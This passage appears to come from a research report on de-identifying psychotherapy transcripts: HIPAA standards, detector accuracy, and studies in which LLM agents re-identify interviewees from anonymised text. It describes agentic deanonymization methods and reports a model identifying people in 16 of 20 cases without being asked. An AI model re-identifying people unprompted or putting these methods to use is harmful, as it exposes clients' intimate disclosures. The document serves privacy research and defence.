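The expert must determine that the risk is "very small" that an anticipated recipient could identify someone from the transcript, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. The clinic must show the expert's documented methods and results to HHS's Office for Civil Rights on request. HIPAA doesn't require the expert to have a particular degree or certificate, but the office would look at their training and their experience de-identifying health data.

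HHS describes the work as a loop. The expert estimates how identifiable the data are, recommends ways to reduce the risk, applies the ones that the clinic accepts and then estimates again. The estimate depends on three properties of each detail in the data:

- Replicability is how consistently a detail stays true of the person. A birth date never changes, while a blood glucose reading is different every time.
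- Availability is whether the detail also appears next to a name in a source that the recipient could get hold of. Marriage registries are often public and laboratory results rarely are. Price matters as well, and HHS notes that the voter register is free in North Carolina but costs more than $15,000 in Wisconsin.
- Distinguishability is how few people share the detail. Year of birth, sex and a three-digit ZIP code together single out about 0.04% of US residents. Full date of birth, sex and a five-digit ZIP code single out more than half.

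A detail carries a high risk of identifying a client when it is permanent, on record elsewhere and true of few people. A client's mood on a particular Tuesday is neither permanent nor on record anywhere else. A divorce is permanent and often on public record, but many people have had one. If a client's brother drowned in a flood that the local paper covered, that is permanent, easy to look up and true of very few people.

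In 2000, HHS considered defining "very small" risk as a maximum probability of identification, such as 0.01, but concluded that it was "premature to assign mathematical precision" to what it called an art. Its guidance still gives no figure, partly because the same data can be safe in one setting and unsafe in another. An expert who approves a corpus for one university team hasn't approved it for open download, where the anticipated recipients include the clients' families.

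Some experts put an end date on their determinations, because new data sources and more powerful computers change the risk of re-identification. HIPAA doesn't require an end date. When a determination expires, the clinic needs an expert to review any future release, but HHS doesn't take the expiry to mean that data already released has become identifiable, so researchers can keep using the copies they have.

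To reduce the risk, an expert can delete a detail (suppression), make it vaguer (generalisation) or replace it with a different one of the same kind (perturbation). In HHS's example table of patients, generalisation changes the age of a 21-year-old to "between 21 and 34", and perturbation changes it to 20. In a transcript, generalisation might change "paramedic" to "health worker", and perturbation might change two brothers to a brother and a sister.

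### k-anonymity

HHS gives k-anonymity as one example of how an expert can show that the risk is small. Data are k-anonymous if each released record matches at least k people on the features a recipient could plausibly use to identify someone. HHS's example lists the age, sex, ZIP code and diagnosis of four patients. After the expert removes sex, replaces age with "under 30" or "over 30" and shortens the ZIP codes, each patient matches one other on everything except diagnosis, so k is 2.

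Suppose that a recipient has narrowed a record down to a group of n people and knows nothing else that would separate them. The recipient can only pick at random, and will be right with probability 1/n. Since k-anonymity ensures that n is at least k, the chance of picking the right person is at most 1/k, which is a half when k is 2 and one in twenty when k is 20. If the recipient has to guess the features first, the chance is lower. Jiang and colleagues calculate it by multiplying the two probabilities:

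P(right person) = P(right group) × 1/n

HHS doesn't set a value for k, the minimum number of records that must share the same identifying details. Grouping records this way limits only the chance of matching a record to a person, which is at most 1/k. If both patients in a group of two had diabetes, a recipient who knew that a neighbour was one of them would learn the neighbour's diagnosis without knowing which record was the neighbour's.

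Experts often don't know how many people in the population match a record. In another of HHS's examples, a dataset contains one 25-year-old man from a region where five 25-year-old men live, so a stranger who picked one of the five at random would have a one in five chance of being right. The expert has no source for the number five, so the expert assumes that the man in the data is the only one in the region and recommends removing his record. HHS calls this conservative, because a record that is unique in the data may not be unique in the population.

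The cautious assumption may be correct for therapy data. The one in five figure holds only if the recipient doesn't know which of the five men is in the dataset. People who live with a client often know that the client is in therapy, and a flatmate who knows which of the men goes to that clinic can identify him with certainty.

Transcripts also have no columns, and no two sessions have the same text, so k is always 1 if the expert treats all of the text as identifying. The expert instead has to decide which of the hundreds of details in a session a recipient might already know, then estimate how many people share them. Census data can show how many 41-year-old women live in Ohio, but not how many people were raised by an aunt and later fell out with her over a house.

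### A worked example

The eight invented lines below come from a single stretch of one client's speech. The middle column follows the Safe Harbor list literally, and the last column shows what an expert might do if the transcript were going into a corpus open to many researchers.

| Client's words | Safe Harbor | Expert's likely change |
|---|---|---|
| "Dr Okafor, I nearly cancelled. I turned 41 on March 9." | Removes "March 9". The therapist's name and the age can stay. | Removes the therapist's name and changes the age to "in my forties". |
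| "My sister Colleen drove down from Toledo with a cake." | Removes "Colleen" and "Toledo". | Nothing more. |
| "She thinks I should go back to work at Larkfield School." | Removes "Larkfield School". | Nothing more. |
| "I was directing the choir when the stage collapsed in 2019." | Removes none of the specifically listed identifiers, though the catch-all may apply. The year can stay. | "I was at work when there was a bad accident." |
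| "It was on the news for a week." | Removes nothing. | Deletes the line. |
| "My friend Marcus was next to me, and he can't walk now." | Removes nothing, because a friend isn't a relative, employer or household member. | "A friend was next to me and was badly hurt." |
| "My husband left that winter. Our twins still ask about it." | Removes "that winter", on a strict reading, because a season is more specific than a year. | Also changes "twins" to "children". |
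| "And then there's the whole Dayton thing, which I can't face today." | Removes nothing, because it isn't clear what Dayton refers to. | Removes "Dayton". |

After the Safe Harbor removals, the text still includes a choir director, a stage collapse in 2019, an injured man called Marcus and the word "Dayton". Anyone with a search engine could probably identify the client in a few minutes.

Whether this version meets Safe Harbor is arguable. The best argument that it doesn't is the catch-all, since directing the choir at that concert is about as distinctive as being president of a state university. The publicised birth is also a close parallel. The client mentions the news coverage, so a staff member who read that line would know about it, and the clinic would then have trouble denying actual knowledge. If software alone had processed the transcript, the clinic could at least argue that it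 lacked that knowledge. Most removal software would have deleted "Marcus" and "Dayton" but left the accident in place.

An expert would focus on the accident because it is high on all three properties. It will always be true of the client, newspapers reported it, and only one person was directing the choir. The sister's cake can stay because no outside source is likely to mention it. The husband's departure is probably the most private thing in the excerpt, but it can stay too because the test under both methods is whether the client can be identified, not how sensitive the story is.

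The expert's version is safer but less useful. It removes the disaster, which a researcher studying how people recover from public disasters would need, but keeps most of what matters to someone measuring self-disclosure. The expert could substitute a different accident of similar severity to preserve the story's outline, but anyone who later quoted the line would be quoting something the client never said. The expert could also leave the accident in and limit the transcript to recipients who agree by contract not to try to identify anyone. HHS allows experts to consider such agreements as a way to reduce the risk of identification.

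### Once the Privacy Rule stops applying

Once a transcript meets either standard, the clinic is equally free to sell it, put it online or send it to a researcher, under the provision that Bricker Graydon reproduces. A company working for the clinic can de-identify the transcript if its business associate agreement allows it. The original transcript remains protected health information because de-identification creates a separate version.

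The Privacy Rule doesn't require a data use agreement for de-identified data, whichever method the clinic used. HHS notes that a clinic may still ask for one, and that the agreement can prohibit re-identification.

The rule also doesn't stop a recipient from trying to work out who the client is. Commenters asked HHS in 2000 to prohibit anyone from re-identifying de-identified health information, and HHS replied in the Federal Register that it had authority only over covered entities. If a clinic re-identifies its own de-identified transcripts, they become protected health information again, and if it hands over the key to its client codes, it has made a disclosure under the rule. But a researcher not covered by HIPAA who identifies the choir director from the excerpt above hasn't violated the Privacy Rule.

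HIPAA's treatment of the limited data set looks backwards. It requires researchers who receive one to promise not to identify anyone, but requires no such promise from those who receive a Safe Harbor transcript, even if the story in it is enough to identify the client. A clinic or publisher that wants that promise has to put it in a contract.

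## Removing identifiers from transcripts

Both HIPAA methods require removing identifying details from a transcript. Many research teams use software for most of this work. A speech recognition program transcribes the recording, a detector marks the identifiers, and another program replaces each one with a tag or an invented substitute. In more careful projects, a person then reads the result. A mistake at one step usually carries over into the next.

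### From audio to text

Researchers judge speech recognition by its word error rate, which is the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. The 25% that Miner and colleagues measured in counselling sessions was an average, and individual sessions ranged from 8% to 74%. Newer software can do much better. *Testing the Utility of Using Large Language Models to Create Personalized Networks* reports that OpenAI's Whisper got 99% of words right in a 2,000-word sample of therapy checked against the audio. That sample is small and comes from a project with six clients, and results elsewhere are worse. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) found that errors made up about 10% of the transcript content, and most were substitutions of one word for another.

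A speech recognition system can have a low overall error rate and still have trouble with names. In the English dictation tests in *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), every system transcribed names less accurately than other words, by up to 9.7 percentage points. Names were only 183 of the 10,776 words, so even the largest gap added just 0.2 points to the overall error rate. Much of the gap came from people who whispered or had a fan running, and it was small in quiet recordings. Therapists' offices are usually quiet, but clients cry and mumble, which may also make names harder to transcribe.

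Some speech recognition errors remove a name from a transcript, while others only make it harder to detect. Writing "calling" for "Colleen" removes the name, but "Kolleen" no longer matches a list of names and is still recognisable to anyone who knows her. Phonetic misspellings and partial names made it hard to extract speakers' names from the council meetings in *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (2026). Speech recognition can also create names that nobody said. In one of Miner and colleagues' sessions, "feeling depressed" was transcribed as "feeling the preston". A detector that treats "Preston" as a surname or an English city could then delete the only trace of the client's depression in that sentence.

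Pillai and colleagues transcribed their 420 supervision sessions with a version of Whisper, used Presidio to remove identifiers, and didn't keep the recordings. This protects the clients, whose voices could identify them, but it also means that nobody can check garbled words against the audio.

### Three kinds of detector

The oldest detectors are rules written by people. A rule might look for anything shaped like a phone number or any word on a list of surnames. *A survey of automatic de-identification of longitudinal clinical narratives* (Yogarajan, Mayo and Pfahringer, 2018) notes that rules need little training data and are easy to modify, but an expert has to write them and they don't transfer well between systems.

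A trained entity recogniser learns from text in which people have marked the identifiers. It uses the surrounding words, so it can often correctly label Jordan as a person in "Jordan called me" and as a country in "we flew to Jordan". Training one takes a lot of labelled text, and it works best on text similar to its training data. Presidio combines this kind of recogniser with pattern matching.

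A large language model can follow a prompt that lists the kinds of identifier and asks it to point them out, or to return the text with each one replaced. This needs no training on labelled notes, but it can be very slow. Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*, timed Presidio at 4,931 words a second and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at 10. At that speed, the Llama model would take about eleven minutes to process an average session from Miner and colleagues' study.

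Two numbers describe how well a detector does:

- **Recall** is the share of all the identifiers in the text that the software finds.
- **Precision** is the share of the software's removals that really were identifiers.

Suppose a transcript has 60 identifiers, and the software removes 75 items, of which 57 are identifiers. Its recall is 57/60, or 95%, and its precision is 57/75, or 76%. The software misses three identifiers and removes 18 harmless words or phrases. The clients' privacy depends mostly on recall, but the transcript's usefulness depends mostly on precision, since a program could get perfect recall by deleting every word.

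In *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, Valentin Burkin tested the three kinds of detector separately on the intensive care nursing notes he had used for development. Patterns alone found 26% of the identifiers, a clinical recogniser 87%, and a language model running on a single workstation 96%. The recogniser and the language model together found 98.7%, because the recogniser caught 19 of the 23 places the language model missed. Their combined precision was 57%, compared with 88% for the language model alone.

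### Scores on clinical notes

Burkin then compared his toolkit, DeidSharp, with other free tools on notes he had set aside for testing. The discharge summaries in the comparison were real, but the hospital had blanked out the identifiers, and Burkin filled the blanks with invented ones.

| Tool | Type | Nursing notes (recall / precision) | Discharge summaries (recall / precision) |
|---|---|---|---|
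| deid | Rules | 97% / 73% | 92% / 96% |
| Philter | Rules | 91% / 7% | 99% / 72% |
| Stanford/Penn | Trained recogniser | 96% / 64% | 74% / 98% |
| DeidSharp | Rules and language model | 97% / 83% | 94% / 99% |
| DeidSharp | Rules, recogniser and language model | 99% / 54% | 95% / 96% |

None of these tools is best at everything. Philter had the highest recall on the discharge summaries, but on the nursing notes about fourteen of every fifteen things it removed weren't identifiers. The Stanford/Penn recogniser dropped 22 points between the two collections, almost entirely because it missed invented names. The deid tool did well on the nursing notes partly because its developers had built it on them. In *An Extensible Evaluation Framework Applied to Clinical Text Deidentification*, Heider and Meystre (2024) ran six off-the-shelf tools on four sets of notes, and average recall for names ranged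 from 49% for deid to 96% for CliniDeID.

A model can find far fewer identifiers when the type of document changes. Zambare and colleagues trained the language model Qwen-7B on Canadian referral letters. It found 90% of the identifiers in other letters from the same set but only 64% of those in American discharge summaries. BERT, an older and much smaller model, stayed at 98%, so the drop isn't inevitable.

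BERT struggled instead with unfamiliar names and addresses. After training on notes with American ones, it found 99% of similar identifiers but only 75% to 83% when the researchers substituted Bengali, Spanish, Mandarin, Hindi or French ones. In a clinic that relied on such a model, clients whose names were unusual in the training data would have the least protection. This looks fairly easy to fix. When the researchers trained BERT on a mixture of naming traditions, it found at least 98% of the identifiers from each of the five, even when they excluded that tradition from the training.

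The large test closest to therapy is a 2016 competition on psychiatric intake records. Yogarajan and colleagues, who describe it, write that psychiatric records are harder to clean than other medical notes because they contain more identifiers. The organisers first tested existing systems on the records without retraining and scored them by F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The best system scored 0.80, the fifth best 0.53 and the seventh 0.19. Once teams could train on psychiatric records, the best score rose to 0.91. Occupations, locations and ID numbers were the hardest to find. These systems are old now, but the systems in the 2026 results also did worse on unfamiliar text. The organisers had replaced the identifiers in the records with realistic substitutes before releasing them. Heider and Meystre report that the collection has since been withdrawn over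 privacy concerns.

Measured recall also depends on the human annotations used as the answer key. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley et al., 2026) tested eight language models on 100 notes from a children's cancer service in Houston, in which three trained annotators had marked the identifiers. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 96% of them. Many of its misses were local shorthand, such as "TCH" for Texas Children's Hospital, and naming those categories in the prompt cut this type of miss from 61 to 13.

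The models also flagged 414 items that the annotators hadn't marked. An expert reviewed 49 of these and judged all of them to be real identifiers. The team then corrected the answer key for the ten notes with the most disagreement, which lowered Claude's recall on those notes from 97% to 85% with the original prompt. The drop across all the notes would be smaller, because these ten were the worst cases. Still, a published recall figure is probably too high if the annotators missed the same identifiers as the software.

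### Why therapy talk is harder

The most relevant test material for therapy is artificial. Roller, Czehmann and colleagues (2026), in *DialogPII*, used a language model to write conversations in several settings, including individual and group therapy. They turned the conversations into synthetic speech, transcribed it with Whisper and marked the personal details in the transcripts. In their data, emergency calls contain many addresses and phone numbers, while therapy sessions contain more references to relationships, jobs and time. Jobs are harder to recognise by their form than addresses because people can describe them in many ways, such as "driving a taxi".

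Clients also use nicknames, which can be ordinary words. A list of names won't include a brother's nickname like "Moose". A language model might infer that Moose is a person from "Moose borrowed my car", but "it was a Moose thing" gives it much less context. Half-explained references to places, like "the Newark thing", are difficult for the same reason. Hospital staff can write their hospital's shorthand into a prompt, but in therapy each client has their own.

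Other details identify a client only in combination. DeidSharp sends text to its language model in pieces of 2,000 characters, so it would split an average session into roughly twenty pieces. A job mentioned in the fifth minute and a town mentioned in the fortieth would never reach the model together. Processing them together wouldn't help much, because the prompt lists the identifiers to find and jobs aren't among them. Roller and colleagues' marking scheme includes jobs and relationships, but it covers indirect identifiers only partly because annotators find them hard to mark consistently. For *Anonpsy* (2026), psychiatrists rated how recognisable patients' stories remained after de-identification. The midpoint of the scale means that a knowledgeable insider might suspect who the patient is even though no explicit identifier is left.

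Some evidence comes from real conversations, though not from therapy. Adeseye, Isoaho and colleagues (2026), in *Local Language Models for Context-Aware Adaptive Anonymization of Sensitive Text*, tested two small models, LLaMA and Phi, offline on an ordinary computer. They used interviews about software at work, 82 conducted by a person and 93 by an AI. In a check of ten transcripts from each set, Phi, the better model, found 91% of the sensitive details in the human-led interviews and 94% in the AI-led ones, with a precision of 97% and 95%. This is encouraging for such small models, especially as the sensitive details included indirect identifiers. But twenty transcripts is a small sample, and the interviewees probably revealed less about their families than therapy clients do.

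In describing their pipeline, Pillai and colleagues don't report how many identifiers Presidio missed. On Zambare and colleagues' discharge summaries, Presidio had a recall of 91% and a precision of 61%. It could do better or worse on conversations with people who have schizophrenia, and the only way to find out is to check a sample.

### The arithmetic of misses

Software with 98% recall can still leave identifiers in a therapy transcript because clients say so much. If a transcript has n identifiers and the software finds each one independently with probability r, the expected number of misses is n(1 − r). The chance of at least one miss is 1 − rⁿ, because rⁿ is the chance of finding them all.

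The illustrative table below assumes 60 identifiers per session, about the average in Burkin's discharge summaries, which may be too high or too low for therapy. The last column covers a client with 43 sessions, close to the average in the Alexander Street transcripts that Chen and colleagues analysed.

| Recall | Expected misses in one session | Chance of at least one miss in a session | Expected misses in 43 sessions |
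|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | 5.4 | 99.7% | 232 |
| 95% | 3.0 | 95% | 129 |
| 98% | 1.2 | 70% | 52 |
| 99% | 0.6 | 45% | 26 |
| 99.9% | 0.06 | 6% | 2.6 |

At 98% recall, about 52 identifiers would remain in this client's transcripts. To have a 95% chance of removing every identifier from all 43 sessions, the software could miss only about one identifier in 50,000, and none of the tools above comes close to that rate.

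At the same recall, short documents are less likely than long ones to still contain an identifier. DeidSharp's best setting missed 10 of the 889 identifiers in 1,307 nursing notes, so more than 99% of the notes had none left. With the same recall and 60 identifiers per session, about half of therapy sessions would still contain at least one.

The formula unrealistically treats each miss as independent. Software that fails to recognise an odd spelling of a sister's name will probably fail again the next time the client mentions her. The 52 misses might therefore be three or four names repeated many times, which would leave more sessions with no missed identifiers but make the remaining names easier to notice. Some misses are also more serious than others. Heider and Meystre rank patients' names as more revealing than clinicians' names, and clinicians' names as more revealing than hospitals'.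 In Palacios and colleagues' notes, 72% of the identifiers were dates, so a tool could find every date, miss many names and still find a large share of the identifiers overall.

### Tags, substitutes and rewriting

The simplest replacement for an identifier is a tag. A tag such as HUSBAND preserves the person's role in the story, but a session about two sisters and a mother-in-law is hard to follow if all three are tagged NAME. Tags also make missed names obvious, because if every other name in the transcript is a tag, a reader knows that the one remaining "Colleen" is real.

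If the software replaces the names it finds with plausible invented ones, a real name it misses looks like the rest. Researchers call this "hiding in plain sight". In the illustrative case above, the 52 real details would be mixed in with more than 2,500 invented ones, and a stranger would have no obvious way to pick them out.

Replacing names with substitutes only works if the substitutions are consistent. Suppose the software changes "Colleen" to "Denise" forty times and misses it twice. The transcript now mentions a sister Denise and, in two places, a sister Colleen who drove the same car from the same town, so a careful reader can guess which name is real. Substitution also does very little to stop the real Colleen from identifying the client, because she can recognize the details about herself.

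Replacing identifiers with invented details can also mislead researchers. Yogarajan and colleagues illustrate the method with a discharge note in which John Smith becomes Thomas Benjamin and 2007 becomes 2027. The original dates are three days apart but the new ones are two days apart, which shortens the patient's stay by a day. In a therapy transcript, a similar error could change how long after a bereavement the client appears to have sought help.

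Adeseye and colleagues also had their models rewrite sentences. One participant's statement that only they and the senior developer could test a prototype game became a statement that a limited number of staff had tested a pilot system, which hides the speaker quite well. Some of their other examples are weaker. A manager at a branch in Jaffna became a manager at "a northern regional branch in Sri Lanka", but Jaffna is the main city in the north of the country, so a colleague could easily guess the branch. The rewriting preserved most of the emotional tone, with an average alignment of 94.8% between the original and the new text, but the rewritten transcripts are no longer verbatim.

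Removing too much can also take out information that researchers need. Pillai and colleagues write that de-identification sometimes removed names and places that mattered for judging the therapist's work. Zambare and colleagues found that Presidio altered clinically relevant information in about 11% of sentences, compared with 1% or 2% for the other tools. When Burkin ran Presidio on nursing notes with all its recognisers on, only 5% of what it flagged was an identifier, and he turned several recognisers off. Broader definitions of an identifier increase this loss. Roller and colleagues mark words like "father" and "best friend" as personal information, and removing all of those from a therapy transcript would leave little to study.

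### Checking by hand

Having language models check their own or each other's work has produced poor results so far. When Burkin asked his model to confirm the identifiers it had listed, it rejected about a quarter of the real ones. Palacios and colleagues tried 14 arrangements in which models checked each other or voted, and none had a better F1 score than a single pass with a good prompt.

People are better than software at some parts of removing identifiers. In Adeseye and colleagues' interviews, more than 98% of what the human reviewer marked was correct, but the reviewer missed more of the indirect identifiers than the models did. A sensible arrangement is to run the software first, then have a person read the output with the client's other sessions in mind.

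How much manual de-identification is practical depends on the size of the project. Zambare and colleagues cite a study in which people de-identified 250 to 350 words a minute. At that speed, an average session from Miner and colleagues' study takes 19 to 26 minutes. De-identifying 420 such sessions, the number in Pillai and colleagues' collection, would take one person roughly 130 to 180 hours, which seems reasonable for a clinical trial. The 22,337 recordings that Mor Naim and colleagues analysed are a little shorter, averaging about 5,900 words, and would take roughly 6,300 to 8,800 hours, or three to four and a half years of full-time work.

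For a collection that large, a team can estimate the software's recall by reading a sample. If a reviewer checks 300 identifiers and the software missed none of them, the team can be about 95% confident that the true miss rate is below 1%. At 60 identifiers a session, that takes only five sessions, ideally from different clients so that the reviewer isn't checking the same few names repeatedly. Showing that the miss rate is below 0.1% would take 3,000 identifiers without a miss, or about 50 sessions.

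## Re-identifying people from de-identified transcripts

Removing every name, date and place from a transcript can still leave enough ordinary details for someone to identify the client by combining them and checking against another source. A surname that the de-identification software missed makes this much easier. Researchers have tested re-identification on forum posts, search histories and interviews, but not yet on real therapy sessions.

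### What an intruder needs

HHS gives three conditions for linking a de-identified record to a person:

- The details in the record are distinctive enough to single the person out.
- Another source, such as a voter register, has a name next to the same details.
- There is some way to match the two, such as a birth date that appears in both.

HHS illustrates re-identification with a table of patients' ages, ZIP codes and sexes next to a voter register that lists the same details along with names. One patient can't be matched to a name, only because they are too young to vote.

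A stranger trying to re-identify a client from a therapy transcript would usually fail to find a source with names to match it against. They would have to rely on details of the client's life that leave a public trace, such as a news story, a professional licence, a business or a thesis. A sister or former husband needs no such source because they already know the client. HHS also warns that the lack of a matching source today doesn't mean the data will stay safe.

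### How many people fit the details

A rough calculation shows how quickly details narrow things down. If N is the number of people the client could be, and each p is the share of people who fit one detail, then:

expected matches = N × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × …

Suppose a client lives in a state of 10 million people, and the transcript reveals three facts about them, true of 1 in 100, 1 in 200 and 1 in 1,000 people. The expected number of people who match all three is 10,000,000 × 1/100 × 1/200 × 1/1,000, or 0.5.

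The client certainly fits, so the 0.5 is roughly the expected number of other people who also fit. If those people occur at random, the chance that there are none is e^(−0.5), or about 61%. A reader who could find everyone who fit and picked one at random would pick the client about 79% of the time.

The multiplication assumes that the facts are independent, meaning that each is as common among people who fit the other facts as in the whole population. This assumption is often wrong. Suppose the 1 in 100 fact is working on a farm and the 1 in 1,000 fact is losing a finger in machinery. If 1 in 20 farm workers has lost a finger that way, the expected number of matches is 25, not 0.5. Multiplying can also overestimate the number of matches. For example, there are far fewer 25-year-old widows than you would get by multiplying the share of widows by the share of 25-year-olds.

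Facts that are fairly safe in one session can identify a client when combined over many. In the earlier worked example, a reader still learns after the expert's changes that the invented choir director is a woman in her forties, that her husband left, and that a friend was seriously injured next to her at work. If those facts are true of 1 in 16, 1 in 10 and 1 in 200 people (illustrative guesses), about 310 people in a state of 10 million fit, which is fairly safe. But the Alexander Street clients whom Chen and colleagues studied have about 43 sessions each. Five more independent facts, each true of one person in five, would cut the expected number of matches from 310 to 0.1. Clients often mention facts this common, such as owning a dog, being the eldest child or having lived abroad.

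Even without the first three facts, ten independent facts, each true of one person in five, would narrow 10 million people to about one. That is roughly one fact every four sessions. Real facts are correlated, so a reader would need more than ten, but 43 sessions contain far more than that.

The detail about the dog is of little use to a stranger, because no source lists dog owners by name along with their birth order and travels. Her sister or ex-husband can use it, and they also have far fewer people to consider. A reader who knows 300 people only needs details that together fit about 1 person in 300. Adeseye and colleagues give the example of "the only woman who is an IT manager in our department", which identifies her to her colleagues but to almost nobody else.

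Knowing that someone is in the collection helps even more, as it did for the flatmate in the k-anonymity example. Suppose a man's sister knows that his sessions are among those of 37 clients. She has 36 other people to rule out, and a fact true of 1 in 100 people leaves only 0.36 of them on average. If she didn't know he was in the collection, one matching fact would be very weak evidence that a transcript was his. A publisher that keeps its contributing therapists' names secret therefore protects clients, probably more than it would by deleting a few extra towns.

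### Facts the client never states

Details that a client never stated outright may also help re-identify them. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested whether language models could infer personal facts from ordinary writing. The researchers collected 520 public Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments and spent about 112 hours labelling what they could tell about each user's age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. Nine models then guessed the same details from the comments. The best model matched the researchers' labels about 85% of the time on its first guess and 95% within three guesses.

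GPT-4 inferred that one commenter was in Melbourne from a complaint about waiting for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre drivers use there. Anonymisation software didn't stop this kind of inference because it left local phrases and other context in place. A model can make such inferences from any text someone gives it, whereas it can leak only text it was trained on.

The 85% measures agreement with the researchers' own labels, which the Reddit users never confirmed, and the comments came from forums likely to contain personal details. The models inferred characteristics, not names, and were not tested on health records or interviews. But Jiang and colleagues, discussed earlier, found that a model could infer sex and neighbourhood from real hospital notes. Knowing either would considerably reduce the number of people a note could describe.

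Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, tested how much someone who already knew a few facts about a record could learn from a cleaned dataset. They used patient descriptions from US medical licensing exam questions and real conversations with ChatGPT. For each original record, they reworded three randomly chosen facts and used a search program to look for the matching record in the cleaned dataset. After Microsoft's Azure tool removed personal information, the program still found the right patient description 79% of the time and the right conversation 82% of the time. The most protective redaction method they tested, in which a model repeatedly infers personal attributes and edits them out, lowered these figures to 54% and 65%.

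The study's best-known figure is that 74% of the information in the exam records remained available after the Azure tool had processed them. This is the share of the original content that the program could recover from the record it matched, not the share of patients it identified. Much of that content is symptoms and history that a researcher would want to keep. The figure for untouched records was 85%, so the tool removed little. The patients are also fictional, and the attack started with three facts from the record, which a stranger wouldn't normally have.

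A relative or former spouse who recognizes someone in a de-identified corpus already knows that person's name, but can learn what they said in therapy. For example, an ex-husband who recognizes his former wife in one of her 43 sessions could read everything she said about him in the other 42.

### Identifying interviewees

The closest real tests use research interviews. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer asked professionals, including 125 scientists, how they use AI at work. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used a language model with web search on the 24 scientists' interviews that mentioned published work, and linked six of them to specific publications. Some of these publications were theses, which have only one author. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

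Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tried to identify the interviewees in 33 interviews from the same group. They judged that the model named nine people correctly, misnamed two and gave no name for the other 22. Neither team had the true names, so both relied on how closely each interview matched the person's public work.

Li reported the problem to Anthropic the day after the release and suggested taking the dataset down, at least temporarily, and asking participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the publication of their raw transcripts and that it had advised them not to share identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It described its redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". That defence is reasonable if the consent form was clear, but the interviewer had also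 told the general workforce group that it wouldn't attribute their statements to them personally. The advice would be useless in therapy, because a client who leaves out anything that might identify them can't talk about much.

To get a test with known answers, Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, created 822 artificial interviews about real people who had publicly introduced themselves in Reddit question-and-answer sessions. A language model wrote each interview using facts from the person's web pages, without naming them. Human judges could not tell these interviews from real ones. The researchers then asked 15 model set-ups to identify the interviewees:

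- The five best set-ups named the right person in 47% to 48% of interviews.
- Three models that anyone can download and run were right 15% to 28% of the time even without web search.
- Among names to which the six strongest set-ups attached high confidence, 89% to 97% were right, so an intruder would know which answers to take seriously.
- Averaged across the set-ups, the models confidently and correctly named 51% of the professors but only 6% of the actors.

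Wen and Li attribute the gap between professors and actors to how distinctive their public records are. A professor's university, subject and publications are indexed and point to one person, while an actor shares their credits with a cast. Similarly, most clients in a therapy corpus would probably be fairly hard for a stranger to identify, but a few, such as academics, business owners and people who have been in the news, would be much easier.

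The method led to the same person in repeated runs for 43 (3.4%) of Anthropic's 1,250 real interviews. This is a better guide to ordinary interviews than the 48%, though again nobody has the true names to check the matches against. The interviews were about work. Therapy clients also talk about family, illness and money, but less of that is on public websites.

### Longer records

Therapy clients say much more than interviewees do. Each artificial interviewee in Wen and Li's study gave eight answers totaling about 800 words. A client who spoke as much as the German patients described earlier would say about 190,000 words over 43 sessions.

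More text makes people easier to identify, at least on Reddit. Lermen and colleagues used a model to match users' comments in a general film forum with their comments in smaller film forums. With 90% of its matches correct, the model identified 3% of users who had mentioned just one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Additional therapy sessions probably add less identifying information, because clients return to the same subjects, but they should still make clients easier to identify.

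The search histories that AOL released in 2006 are closer to therapy transcripts in length and intimacy. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) chose 40 long histories in which the same places, jobs or interests recurred, and excluded people who had searched for their own names. A model with web access identified ten people, and the researchers found public evidence to support each identification. Identifying someone also links them to their searches about illness, lawsuits and family crises. Because the team picked those 40 from about 1.6 million histories, the one in four success rate doesn't apply to AOL users generally.

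Ko and colleagues also found that a model may identify people without being asked. In a controlled test, they gave models an ordinary analysis task with an anonymised source and a second source containing matching clues. Claude 4.5 identified the right person in 16 of 20 cases. A clinic researcher who gives an AI agent both a transcript and an appointment list could get the patient's name without asking for it. This risk is much lower in Chen and colleagues' set-up, which sends a model one turn and some of the preceding conversation to rate.

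### How much stronger redaction helps

Wen and Li also tested defences on 143 of their artificial interviews, all of which at least one model had previously solved. This selection makes the success rates higher than they would be for a random sample, but the comparison between defences is still useful.

| What the researchers did to the interviews | Average share of interviewees identified |
|---|---|
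| Nothing further | 75% |
| Masked named entities with Presidio | 62% |
| Masked named entities, then paraphrased | 46% |
| Removed phrases that a trained model marked as identifying | 35% |
| Replaced identifying details with false ones | 34% |

Pillai and colleagues used Presidio on their supervision sessions. After Presidio had processed the interviews, at least one model could still identify 85% of the interviewees. The clues were mostly ordinary phrases, such as a role mentioned together with a project and a period of time, which contain few names to mask. False details worked better, but some models treated the resulting contradictions as transcription errors and still identified the right person.

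Each of the stronger methods also changes what the speaker said. Mandal and colleagues wrote in 2025 that rewriting was untested on conversations and could hide linguistic cues that matter for diagnosis. Wen and Li's paraphrasing result partly addresses the lack of testing, although their conversations were artificial. It doesn't address the risk of hiding diagnostic cues, such as a depressed client's flat, repetitive phrasing, which a paraphraser would tidy up.

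The closest test on mental health text is *Anonpsy*, which reports ratings of how recognisable patients' stories remained. On a scale of 1 to 5, where higher means riskier, narratives that a language model had simply rewritten averaged 2.8, and Anonpsy's own versions averaged 1.5. These ratings are opinions, since nobody tried to identify the patients.

### How likely is a real attack?

The intruders in these experiments had advantages that a real one may lack.

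| Study | Text | Health or interview text? | What made the task easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staab and colleagues | Reddit comments | Neither | Forums likely to contain personal details |
| Xin and colleagues | Exam patients and ChatGPT conversations | Fictional health text | Three facts from the record itself |
| Ko and colleagues | AOL search histories | Neither | Histories chosen for their recurring details |
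| Li | Scientists' interviews | Interviews | Published papers to match |
| Lermen and colleagues | Forum posts and scientists' interviews | Interviews, in part | Users who had publicly linked their accounts, or published papers |
| Wen and Li | Artificial and real interviews | Interviews | For the artificial ones, people with public web pages |

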